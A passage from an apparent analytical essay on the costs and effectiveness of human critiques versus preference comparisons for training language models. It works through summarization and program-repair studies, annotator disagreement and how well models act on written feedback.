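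The same person also did all three tasks on a post, starting with the comparison, so they already knew the post when they began the critique. Someone hired only to write critiques would have to read it first. If reading takes 30 seconds and the comparison time in the table includes it, a critique on its own would take 212.5 seconds, or 3.5 times as long as a comparison. If the comparison time excludes reading, a comparison on its own would take 91.5 seconds, and the ratio would fall to 2.3.

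Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on the dataset and the human evaluations together. They give only the total, but we can use it to estimate the most each task could have cost. At the average times, all three tasks on the 5,000 training posts would take about 610 hours. If pay was proportional to time, annotation cost at most about $66 an hour, or $3.30 per critique and $1.10 per comparison. The true prices must be lower, because the $40,000 also covered the evaluations and the smaller datasets.

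### 5,000 critiques or 14,800 comparisons?

Critiques seem to provide more information than ratings for the same cost. At the earlier estimate of 0.3 bits per comparison, three comparisons carry about 0.9 bits, and a critique that names a missing fact probably carries more. But the information only helps if training can use it. ILF turns each critique into one better summary, and some of what the annotator meant is bound to get lost.

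The summarization study favors comparisons, at least on annotation time. Making 5,000 comparisons takes about 85 hours, while the critiques for the ILF model took 253. Evaluators also preferred the summaries that a reward model trained on the comparisons picked from 64 samples (best-of-64) to the ILF model's summaries. However, generating 64 samples for every summary takes extra compute, which offsets some of the saving in annotation time.

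Tripling the number of comparisons would not triple their usefulness either. On held-out pairs, the reward model predicted people's choices 53.4% of the time after training on 100 comparisons, 67.2% after 1,000 and 73.4% after 5,000. If accuracy kept rising at the latest rate per doubling of the data, 14,800 comparisons would bring it to about 78%. That may be optimistic, because if each annotator picks the truly better summary 81% of the time, as in the simple model used earlier, even a perfect judge of summaries would predict their choices only 81% of the time.

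Nobody seems to have run the following experiment, which could settle the matter for a given task. Separate groups of annotators would get the same budget, including time for reading and training. One group would write critiques, another would make comparisons, and a third would write ideal answers. The researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each group's work, using the best method for that kind of data, and test the models with the same compute per answer. They would also need to repeat the experiment with several budgets, since one form of feedback might be better for the first 50 hours and another for the next 500.

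### When is it cheaper to criticize than to write the answer?

A common argument for critiques is that criticizing a piece of work is easier than doing it. For Reddit summaries, writing a critique took only 13 seconds (7%) less than writing an ideal summary, and with standard errors of about six seconds on each average, there may have been no saving at all. Good summaries are very short. The annotators' summaries were only about twice as long as their critiques, so most of the time must have gone into deciding what to write. The order of the tasks may also hide part of the saving, because before writing an ideal summary, annotators had already compared two others and found the main fault in a third, and they were allowed to reuse parts of those summaries.

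Writing a critique instead of a corrected answer should save more time when the answer is long. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), critiques of general-purpose answers, including answers to programming and science questions, averaged 438 characters, while the versions that a separate group of editors wrote in response averaged 1,813. Someone who spots a mistake in the third paragraph of a long answer doesn't have to write the other paragraphs. Most of the time saved is lost if the only way to find the mistake is to solve the whole problem, as with a subtle error in a proof.

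Programming lies in between. Chen and colleagues had annotators choose one of up to ten failed programs, write a critique of it and repair it with as few changes as possible. Each sample cost $23 and took 27 minutes on average. The fastest tenth took four minutes or less and the slowest tenth 43 minutes or more. These figures don't separate the critique from the repair. Chen and colleagues expect critiques to be less work than repairs, because a repair can also involve restructuring the program, looking things up in documentation and testing.

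Even so, a cheaper critique doesn't guarantee a cheaper training example. A person's repair can go straight into the training data, but a critique is only useful to ILF if the refining model manages to act on it. Chen and colleagues say their final model used 122 pieces of feedback, 44 to train the refining model and 78 to produce its repairs. But the 78 successful repairs came from critiques on 128 exercises, and the other 50 critiques led to no successful repair, so by this count the method needed 172 critiques. A critique therefore has to cost less than 61% as much as a repair ($78/128$) before it becomes the cheaper way to get a training example, even leaving out the 44 repairs that trained the refining model.

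A rating takes almost no effort in this setting because unit tests show whether each program passes or fails. On these exercises, every program failed.

### What do experts charge?

Prices for judgments vary enormously with who makes them. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team used fewer than 20 trained annotators to make comparisons for reward models. For *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers compared or scored answers written by language models. For *LexPilot*, two experts in China with master's degrees in law checked whether 800 legal questions, which hired undergraduates had written, contained enough information to answer. The table gives the prices, with averages per judgment worked out from each project's totals:

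| Source | Type of judgment | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) | comparison | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| *LexPilot* (2026) | complete or incomplete | 67 seconds | $0.28 |
| *JudgmentBench* (2026) | comparison or rubric score | about 5 minutes | about $16 |

The two legal projects differ mostly in hourly rates. The experts in China earned $15 an hour. The last row is an estimate of the value of the lawyers' time, at $1,000 an hour for those from a partner firm and $125 for those recruited through a data company.

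None of these people wrote critiques, but the lawyers' times suggest how the gap between critiques and ratings might change for expert work. On Reddit, a critique took two minutes longer than a comparison. If a lawyer who already spends five minutes reading and judging needed two more minutes to write down the main fault, a critique would take about 40% longer than a rating, instead of three times as long. A legal critique would probably need more than two extra minutes, but writing a sentence instead of clicking a button should still matter less when reading and thinking take up more of the time.

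This makes it attractive to ask for both at once. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did so for over 40,000 pairs of answers. Annotators rated how much better one answer was than the other and gave a reason of 10 to 50 words. The prompts and answers came from HelpSteer3, where annotators had written critiques of 50 to 250 words, so unlike the Reddit data, the two datasets together contain ratings and critiques of the same answers. Wang and colleagues say their two vendors based pay for HelpSteer3 on factors such as expertise and local living costs, but they give no prices.

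### Finding good annotators and checking their work

Hiring and training people costs money whichever form of feedback they give. Scheurer and colleagues recruited experienced annotators through the data company Surge AI, tested them, and selected 31. They also kept revising the instructions, which covered five subtasks per post for the training data. A team has to pay costs like these for either ratings or critiques, so they make the relative difference in total cost smaller.

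Discarded work has the opposite effect, because throwing away a critique wastes more money than throwing away a rating. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers paid everyone but kept only the better workers' responses, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students were cheaper by that measure, at $68.75. Lambert describes similar waste on a larger scale in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF. A smaller contract for ratings costs about $500,000 and delivers data over six weeks, and buyers should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

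Comparisons are also much easier to check than critiques. Scheurer and colleagues found 70% agreement by counting how often annotators chose the same summary. This doesn't work for critiques, because one annotator may complain that a summary omits the request for advice and another that it gets an age wrong, and both may be right. Scheurer and colleagues instead reviewed the written feedback by hand when selecting annotators. Spending one minute checking each of the 5,000 critiques would add 83 hours to the 253 spent writing them.

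Chen and colleagues checked every critique in the programming data themselves. They also required each repair to pass the tests and to change less than about half of the program. They kept 195 of a possible 321 samples. If they paid for an attempt at every exercise, each usable sample cost about $38 rather than $23.

HelpSteer3 makes part of the check automatic by putting a rating inside the critique. Each critique had to begin with "The response is", then "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly", then "helpful". Three to five people critiqued each answer, and Wang and colleagues kept the three critiques whose opening phrases agreed best. If even those three disagreed too much, the team dropped the prompt from the data used to teach models to write critiques. The opening phrase is in effect a feedback template that a person fills in, so the usual statistics can be applied to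 it. But comparing opening phrases doesn't detect when two annotators call an answer "partially helpful" for contradictory reasons.

The ratings in HelpSteer3-Preference went through a similar filter, and agreement afterwards was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That figure can't be compared with the 70% for the Reddit comparisons, because the team had already removed the ratings that agreed least.

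If people also do the rewriting, someone has to check that too. Early in the HelpSteer3 project, many editors ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought best, often by deleting text, which is less effort than adding it. The project had to redo those edits. Wang and colleagues also asked editors to summarize their changes, and then used a language model to see which critiques the summary had addressed. (They got some of their money back by using over 3,000 pairs of bad and good edits as training data for a reward model.)

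### Computing costs and old ratings

Having a model do the rewriting usually costs little. In the summarization study, each critique led to five refinements, and the scorer answered five questions about each. Suppose that the post, draft, critique and instructions total 500 tokens and each refinement is 50. For each critique, the refining model would read 2,500 tokens and write 250, and the scorer would read another 13,750. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 Pro at $21 per million tokens read and $168 per million written. At those prices, the total would be about 38 cents per critique. At the study's upper estimate for a model run on one's own hardware, 25 cents per million tokens, it would be less than half a cent. Long answers, or models that reason at length before they write, would raise the cost considerably.

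Templates need no refinements, and once ratings exist, a program can fill in any number of templates. They do make training sequences longer, because most sequences in Chain of Hindsight contain at least two answers. This adds little for a long Reddit post with two short summaries, but it nearly doubles the length for a short question with two long answers, compared with supervised finetuning on the better answer. The extra computing is still cheap compared with human labor. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so an extra answer of 400 tokens adds about $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations for a model with 6 billion parameters. A processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second needs about a seventh of a second for that, while a person took a minute to compare the answers.

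The biggest saving from templates comes from reusing ratings that someone else has already paid for, as the Chain of Hindsight researchers did with their three datasets. The drawback is that old ratings reflect other models' answers and other annotators' tastes. Scheurer and colleagues trained one reward model on 90,000 older comparisons of Reddit summaries and another on 5,000 of their own. At their annotators' speed, the older set would have taken over 1,500 hours and the new one 85. On 500 new pairs, the small set gave 73.4% accuracy and the large one 68.6%. On the 200 pairs of the development set, the two were nearly equal, at 69.5% and 69.0%. For the new task, 85 hours of fresh ratings were therefore at least as useful as the much larger collection. On test pairs from the older dataset, the old comparisons did better, giving 69.3% accuracy against 61.9% for the new ones.

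*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a similar problem at a much larger scale. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding comparisons that had passed the team's selection process improved it steadily. Lambert also notes that ratings work best when they are of outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team may have to buy new ratings as its model changes.

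Critiques become outdated in the same way, because a new model makes different mistakes. Chen and colleagues note that ILF needs new critiques for each new combination of model and task. The refinements stay useful longer. A good summary of a Reddit post is still good after the model that wrote the flawed draft is no longer used, and another team can finetune on it as they would on a human-written summary.

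## How do the care and variety of feedback change what a model learns?

Critiques justify their higher price only if a model uses what they contain. Chen and colleagues tested this on CodeGen before finetuning it. They showed the model a failed program with an annotator's critique, plus a worked example of a repair, and asked for a corrected version. They then repeated the test with each program paired with a critique of a different program. At least one of ten repairs passed the unit tests on 13.8% of exercises with the matching critiques, compared with 4.0% with the mismatched ones.

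Shuffling is a good control because it keeps the same critiques, written with the same care, and changes only whether each one fits its program. With shuffled critiques, single attempts succeeded 0.4% of the time. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 3.9% of the time ($1 - 0.996^{10}$), almost exactly the observed result, so these repairs look like luck spread evenly over the exercises. With matching critiques, single attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, so at least one of ten would succeed 18% of the time if all exercises were equally hard. The observed rate was lower, at 13.8%, which means that the successes clustered on certain exercises, presumably those where CodeGen could follow the critique.

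The test has no version without a critique, and an unrelated critique may well be worse than none. So part of the gap could come from unrelated critiques misleading the model.

A critique also helps more when the draft is poor. In the 2022 pilot on summaries, evaluators ranked five summaries of each post, including the draft. When the draft came fourth, rewrites made with a critique beat it 83.0% of the time, against 49.0% for rewrites made without one. When the draft came second, the figures were 7.8% and about 31%. Much of that reversal comes from the scoring. Only one summary can rank above a draft in second place. Scheurer and colleagues note that the model often just copied the draft when it had no critique, and a copy ties with the draft, which counts as half a win.

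### How did model-written critiques compare in 2023?

Chen and colleagues also replaced the annotators with InstructGPT (text-davinci-002), an OpenAI model that wrote both the critiques and the repairs. They finetuned CodeGen on its repairs and tested the result on the same 100 exercises as before:

| Source of critiques and repairs | One attempt passes | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
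| No finetuning | 26% | 59% |
| InstructGPT, shown one example | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT, shown two examples | 25% | 59% |
| Human critiques, repairs by the trained refining model | 36% | 68% |

Training on InstructGPT's work brought no improvement, and with one example it apparently made CodeGen worse. To find out why, the researchers read 50 critiques from each source and labeled the bugs they dealt with. (One critique could have several labels. The lengths are averages over the full datasets.)

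| | People | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bugs addressed | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Average length in words | 68.9 | 24.2 |
| Concerns logic | 30% | 46% |
| Concerns formatting | 36% | 14% |
| Finds nothing to fix | 0% | 14% |
| Unrelated to the program | 0% | 8% |

All of these programs had failed their tests, so a critique that found nothing to fix was wrong. In one exercise, the program had to produce each tuple in a list (a tuple is a fixed sequence of values) with its frequency added at the end. CodeGen's program put the whole tuple inside a new one instead of extending it. The annotator explained that the program needed an asterisk to unpack the tuple, while InstructGPT wrote, "The function works as intended."

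Feedback can be careful without being well written. In an exercise on the angle of a complex number, an annotator correctly explained, in rather rough English, that a comma should be a plus sign. InstructGPT instead recommended the function atan2, which doesn't accept complex numbers in Python.

The people writing critiques, however, had instructions to write one to four sentences on both what was wrong and how to fix it, along with examples of good and bad feedback. Chen and colleagues also discarded incorrect critiques, which at least partly explains why none of the human critiques were unrelated.

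It is also hard to tell how much of the difference in CodeGen's final score came from the critiques, because InstructGPT also wrote the repairs. The repairs were often correct even when the critique was wrong, so they probably depended little on it. They were in effect InstructGPT's own solutions, and may have been as unfamiliar to CodeGen as the reference programs that also did not improve it. A follow-up used 50, 100 or 200 exercises and kept only the repairs that passed the tests. More exercises helped a little, but the results were still worse than with human critiques. Incorrect programs can't explain that gap, because the filter had removed them.

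Text-davinci-002 is several generations out of date, so the comparison is better evidence of what a poor critique looks like than of whether people or models write better critiques today.

### What if one critique covers several bugs?

The more bugs a critique covered, the less often the trained refining model produced a working program, a decline that Chen and colleagues describe as monotonic in their 2024 paper.

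Programs with more bugs are harder to repair in any case, so the decline doesn't show that long critiques confuse the model. If the refining model fixed any given bug 40% of the time, independently of the others, it would repair 40% of programs with one bug, 16% of those with two and 6% of those with three, which is roughly the pattern observed. Giving the model the same critiques one bug at a time could separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest doing this, and they cite earlier work in which CodeGen models often followed instructions better when these came in several steps.

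When unit tests select the training data, critiques need to cover every bug. If a program has two bugs and the critique mentions only one, the repair will probably fail the tests and never reach the finetuning set. A rewritten summary that fixes one of three faults, however, is still an improvement. In the pilot, critiques usually made several points, and the selected rewrites incorporated at least one of them 72% of the time, compared with 15% for rewrites made without a critique. An instruction to name only the most important fault is therefore reasonable for summaries but could ruin a dataset of program repairs.

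### Two researchers or 31 annotators?

The two summarization studies seem to offer a test of variety. In the pilot, two of the researchers wrote all the critiques, and their instructions told them to say how to improve the summary. In the 2023 study, 31 annotators could phrase their criticism however they liked. The win rates in the last three rows of the table are for models trained on 100 examples, and for the model that wrote the drafts:

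| | 2022 pilot | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements per critique | 20 | 5 |
| Choice of refinement | similarity to the critique | a language model's answers to five questions |
| Passes over the training data | 4 | 1 |
| Test posts | 100 | 698 |
| Judges | one of the researchers | independent evaluators |
| Opponent | summaries by Reddit users | summaries by the annotators |
| Win rate of the draft-writing model | 35.0% | 22.5% |
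| Win rate after finetuning on drafts | 44.0% | 19.6% |
| Win rate after ILF | 51.0% | 19.6% |

With 100 critiques, ILF beat the model that wrote the drafts by 16 points in the pilot but lost to it by about 3 points in the later study. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the later study's more varied critiques were a significant cause of the difference.

Their best evidence is the way they chose refinements. The pilot used a text-embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $E$ is the embedding model, $c$ the critique and $y_i$ the $i$-th refinement, the method picks the refinement with the highest cosine similarity:

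$$\frac{E(c)\cdot E(y_i)}{\lVert E(c)\rVert\,\lVert E(y_i)\rVert}.$$

Choosing the refinement most similar to the critique makes sense if the critique contains most of a good summary. In one example from the pilot, a woman's boyfriend has invited her to spend Mother's Day with his parents. According to the critique, the summary should mention that the couple haven't talked about a future together and that the "original poster" can't spend the day with her own mother. The selected refinement includes both facts, but it also copies the phrase "original poster", although the draft was in the first person. Selecting for similarity can favor borrowed phrasing as well as the right content.

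A critique such as "this is too vague to be useful" describes the fault but contains nothing that belongs in a better summary. If a critique says to remove the word "committed", a refinement that keeps the word may even look more similar to the critique than one that removes it. With the 2023 critiques, the most similar refinement beat a random one 48.3% of the time, no better than chance.

The method that worked in the pilot failed on the new critiques. But the number of writers and their instructions both changed, and critiques written freely by just two researchers might have led to the same failure.

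The results for the finetuned models are even harder to attribute to variety. Finetuning on the drafts uses no critiques, yet it also did worse in the later study, going from beating the draft-writing model by 9 points in the pilot to losing by about 3, so something other than the critiques must have changed. One possible cause is the training, which made four passes over the 100 examples in the pilot and only one in the later study. Scheurer and colleagues also list different prompts. The pilot's small test set makes its results noisy as well, with standard errors of about five points.

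### What does a model learn if most critiques are about omissions?

More than three quarters of the critiques in the 2023 study concerned coverage, partly because the drafts were usually well short of the length limit and partly because of the instructions. Annotators saw a list of qualities and were told that those near the top mattered more. "Essence", which includes how well the summary covers the important information, came first, accuracy third, and conciseness fifth. A list that began with accuracy would probably have produced a different mix of critiques from the same drafts.

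Limiting each critique to one fault may have hidden less than one would expect, because annotators said that 92% of their critiques covered every important shortcoming. If they were right, at least 16% and at most about 24% of drafts had important accuracy faults. The lower figure counts only drafts where accuracy was the main complaint. The upper figure assumes that every draft with a second important fault also had an inaccuracy.

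The 5,000 critiques included about 3,850 on coverage, 800 on accuracy and 250 on coherence. Most critiques therefore give a reason to add something to the summary, such as a request for advice or the length of a relationship. A model finetuned on the rewrites should learn to include more of the post and to recognize the kinds of facts that readers of such summaries want.

The model should learn much less about accuracy, and only partly because there are fewer examples. Suppose a draft says that the boyfriend admitted to an affair when he denied it. ILF's training example contains only the correct version, so nothing marks it as the correction of a mistake the model is likely to make. Adding facts also creates more opportunities for error. If each fact in a summary is right 95% of the time, a summary with three facts is fully correct 86% of the time, and one with five facts 77% of the time.

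The model would also learn little about when to stop, because the 48-token cap meant annotators seldom had reason to complain about length. Without the cap, the finetuned model's tendency to include more could easily make its summaries too long. These are predictions, because the evaluators ranked summaries by overall quality and didn't score coverage and accuracy separately.

The programming data have a different bias, toward easy fixes, because annotators had to pick a failed program that looked easy to correct. This probably explains why formatting was the most common complaint, at 36%. A program that computes the right answer but returns it in the wrong form is easier to correct than one with a fundamentally wrong approach. Part of ILF's improvement on these exercises may therefore have come from learning the expected output format.

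A team could change the mix of critiques by asking for equal numbers on each topic, but annotators would then have to look for accuracy faults in accurate summaries, and some would criticize trivial details. It would be better to choose drafts that have the relevant faults. To teach accuracy, the team could collect drafts with factual errors and ask annotators to explain the errors.

### What happens when annotators disagree?

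More annotators will average out disagreement that is plain error, but some disagreement has other causes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the influences on people's judgments. It warns that annotators' standards can drift over time, and recommends periodic audits and calibration tasks, which check annotators against a common standard. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which disagreement came from ambiguous text, different interpretations or different values. It also describes a recent study in which the demographic mix of the annotators, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement could all change how the trained model behaved.

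What disagreement does to a model depends on the training method. Suppose 60% of annotators want detailed summaries and 40% want short ones, and the original model writes each kind half the time:

- With ILF, each annotator's critiques lead to rewrites of the kind that annotator prefers. A model that fits the rewrites perfectly writes detailed summaries 60% of the time.
- With good and bad labels made from comparisons, half of all pairs contain two summaries of the same kind and don't reveal any preference. By the earlier probability argument, the model writes detailed summaries 55% of the time when it gets the good label.
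- A reward model scores detailed summaries higher, because most people prefer them. If it picks the best of 64 samples, nearly every summary will be detailed.

The third method makes the model follow a modest majority's preference almost every time. This is fine if the minority made mistakes, but bad if 40% of users really want something shorter. ILF keeps both styles but gives them out at random, so many users would still get the wrong one. To do better, the model needs information about what each user wants.

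*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) criticizes reward models for discarding information about whether people disagreed. One remedy is to keep several annotators' votes on each comparison instead of just the majority's choice. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets of this kind, and tests reward models that predict a spread as well as an average score. Suppose people's scores for answers $a$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed, with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$. The share of people who prefer $a$ is then

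$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60–40 split can mean that two answers are nearly equal and everyone's scores are close together, or that they differ a lot on average but people's tastes differ even more. The votes alone can't distinguish these cases, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the formula's result unchanged. Critiques could help here. If one group complains about missing details and the other about length, the disagreement is clearly about taste.

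*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also raises a more basic objection, that many annotations don't express a real preference. This can happen under the Reddit instructions, which let annotators choose either summary when neither was better, and let them base a choice on a single small detail. An arbitrary choice is then recorded the same way as a firm judgment. Annotators writing a critique would at least have to give a reason, though they could make one up because their employer asked for it.

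### Can a written reason expose a bias?

Hiring more annotators doesn't remove errors that most annotators share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions verbosity bias, the tendency to think that longer answers are more helpful. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) argues that a single preference doesn't separate the qualities behind it, so a model may learn to favor length or politeness instead of quality. Confidence could have the same effect, because an annotator who can't check the facts may choose the answer that sounds more certain. That choice is recorded the same way as one based on accuracy. If the annotator instead writes that the other answer gets a date wrong, someone can look up the date.

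*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a related problem. In early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs that reflected opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. This could happen if half the annotators reward detail and half reward brevity, because neither quality then predicts the winner overall. A feature that both groups weakly prefer, such as bullet points, may become the best available clue, even though nobody considers it important.

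To fix this, the team had a model write down what each preference was about before labeling the pair. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, this improved language models' labels, and the descriptions could also be used to avoid conflicting preferences. These descriptions are close to critiques because they state how the two answers differ, which a bare comparison leaves out.

### Varied wording and varied content

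Templates vary the wording of feedback, but every version expresses the same rating. When Chain of Hindsight compared templates with bare labels, judges usually couldn't choose between the results.

Scheurer and colleagues' scorer answered five versions of a question about each refinement, which provides another small test of wording. Used separately, the versions beat random selection between 50.0% and 58.0% of the time, and their average score did so 56.0% of the time. Averaging is a sensible precaution when nobody knows in advance which wording will work. But each result has a standard error of about three points, so chance alone could produce a spread this large.

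Feedback varies in content when it identifies different faults. Three critiques of summaries might mention a missing request for advice, a wrong age and a confusing pronoun. Templates such as "a bad summary", "a worse summary" and "not a good summary" can't convey those differences. A language model could paraphrase the first critique in ten ways, which might help a model that refines summaries recognize the same complaint in unfamiliar words, but none of the paraphrases would mention the wrong age.

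Varied content is harder to get because it requires answers with different faults and annotators who know enough to notice them. It also makes the rest of the process more difficult, as the failure of similarity-based selection showed. The shuffled critiques in the programming test were as varied as the originals in wording and content, but they were nearly useless because they described the faults of other programs.

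## What happens as models grow and feedback comes in rounds?

ILF needs a refining model that can do what a critique asks, and in 2023 only very large models could. Scheurer and colleagues tested this on a task so simple that a program could write the problems and mark the answers. Each problem was a sentence with up to ten insults and the words "nice person", plus an instruction to remove one, two or three of the insults and leave the rest unchanged. In their example, the model has to remove "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot". The table shows how often each size of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence (the sizes are outside estimates):

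| Parameters | GPT-3 | Version finetuned to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.8% |

Even 38.5% is poor for such a simple edit, but exact matching probably makes the models look worse than they were. In the example, the target sentence also drops a comma that the instruction doesn't mention, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would fail.

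The test can't show how large a model has to be, because it included nothing between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Training can also make up for some of the difference, as it did for the 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen when Chen and colleagues taught it to repair programs. (Chain of Hindsight depended on size too, since it beat supervised finetuning only with larger models.)

### How well do current models act on critiques?

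Recent tests on much harder problems give different results for how much good feedback models fail to use. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the final answer. The model could try again up to ten times. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off. On AIME, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the good feedback. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

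Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model still got the answer wrong after receiving clear and accurate feedback. They had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that Claude never solved, and it put between 63% and 100% of them in this category, depending on the dataset. Some of these percentages must come from very few questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the GPQA split for Claude with extended thinking was 85.7% to 14.3%, which would match six questions out of seven.

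"Resistance" may also be the wrong word, because a critique that explains one mistake without giving the answer still leaves the model to work out the rest. When the task was to multiply five-digit numbers using the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, no model got above 20% after ten rounds, which looks more like inability than resistance. But repeating earlier answers was part of the problem. Accuracy improved when the researchers had two of the Llama models generate 25 answers at a time and discarded any the model had already given, though it stayed below the target. The failures had no clear link to the models' confidence or to how familiar the topic was, and different models failed on different questions.

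Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, got much better results by telling models what their answers lacked. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems, from law essays to mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. After each attempt, they told the model which items it had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4% by the fifth turn, and most large models scored above 90%. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gained only 28.7 points. Without feedback, even strong models barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gained 1.8 points.

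The two studies can be reconciled because they ask different things of the model. A checklist item often describes what the answer should contain and is later used to score it, so the model may only have to add a sentence. Jiang and colleagues hid the answer, so the model had to work it out. Once a flaw has been pointed out, models seem to be much better at adding missing content than at redoing a faulty derivation. This should help ILF on summaries, where most critiques concern omissions.

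Larger models use critiques better, but they also need them less. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model plant errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect. They then asked a large and a small model to improve the answers with and without feedback, and did the same with real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. The table shows how often the models fixed the fault:

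| Fault and model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted error, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaint, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The small model gained more, yet with feedback it still fixed fewer faults than the large model did without any. (The figures for real complaints are less reliable, because the model that judged the fixes agreed only weakly with human annotators there.)

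As refining models improve, critiques of obvious faults should lose much of their value, and the useful critiques will be about things a model can't work out by itself. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Seq@K*, on a benchmark of domain knowledge. Of the requirements that a model's first answer had missed, its best later attempt met 36.5% when it started afresh each time, 34.4% when it was told only that it had failed, and 36.8% when it got critiques from a model that didn't know the grading criteria. When the critic knew the criteria, the figure was 73.8%. In programming, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 to 26 points just from learning that its program had failed. Yen and colleagues think this is because the model could find the bug on its own.

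Even recent models often fail to act on all of the feedback they receive. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check 842 revisions, and it judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs who had to decline questions about anything else, but it answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. When told this was wrong, it kept the answer and changed only the job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to commissions. Qwen3 Coder Flash, a programming model, resubmitted the same program in 48% of its revisions.

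A revision can also address the whole critique but break something that was right before, and this risk is considerable in long texts. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents that search the web and write research reports. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes, but when the feedback asked for new or corrected content, 24% to 39% of the points a report had already covered became weaker or disappeared. With ILF, the model would train on the damaged text along with the correction, because the scorer checks only for the correction.

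Asking the scorer which text is better overall isn't a safe alternative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where the rewrite made with feedback fixed a planted error and the one made without it did not. When the large model had written the rewrites, Gemini 3.1 Pro, given both but not the feedback, chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. A scorer for long answers therefore needs to be given the critique, and a separate check has to confirm that the rest of the text was preserved.

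Feedback also works less well late in a conversation. On the logic puzzles in *In-Place Feedback* (2025), models kept the correct parts of their answers but were less likely to apply new corrections as the exchange got longer. It helped to edit the answer directly and let the model continue from the corrected passage. ILF mostly avoids this problem because each rewrite starts from one draft and one critique.

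### From 100 critiques to 5,000

A better refining model gets more out of each critique, but a team still has to decide how many to buy. Scheurer and colleagues trained ILF models on 100, 1,000 and 5,000 critiques. The win rate against the annotators' summaries was 19.6% with 100 critiques and 31.3% with 5,000. They show the result for 1,000 only in a chart, but they report that summaries improved steadily with more feedback. The average gain was

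$$\frac{31.3 - 19.6}{\log_2(5000/100)} \approx 2.1 \text{ points per doubling.}$$

If the trend continued, it would take nine more doublings to reach 50%, the point where the model's summaries would be as good as the annotators'. That is about 2.6 million critiques, or some 130,000 hours of writing. This estimate is nearly worthless because the standard errors alone allow anything from about 500,000 critiques to over 100 million, and three points are too few to show whether the curve is about to flatten.

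Most of ILF's gain from more examples may also have little to do with critiques. Finetuning on the unimproved drafts gave the same 19.6% with 100 examples and rose to 27.3% with 5,000. So finetuning without critiques produced 7.7 of the 11.7 points, and ILF's lead grew from nothing to 4 points. The original GPT-3 wasn't trained to follow instructions, so the early examples probably taught it the basic task of writing a summary. A team that starts with a current assistant probably won't see that part of the gain.

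Some experimental details make the curve's shape even less certain. The learning rate was different for each dataset size, and the researchers got one setting wrong for 1,000 critiques, though they think it made little difference. Evaluators ranked six summaries at a time, so they probably judged the three sizes in separate batches. Win rates in this study could shift from one evaluation to another.

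### Why do critiques go out of date?

All 5,000 critiques concerned drafts by the same model, and collecting more of them would eventually stop helping. Let $q$ be the distribution of refinements that ILF trains on. On average, a training example from $q$ moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

If the model has learned to write exactly this kind of refinement, then $p_\theta = q$, and the sum becomes $\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. Further examples of the same quality can't improve the model, so the purpose of a new round is to produce better refinements. People critique the improved model's drafts, so the rewriting starts from better text.

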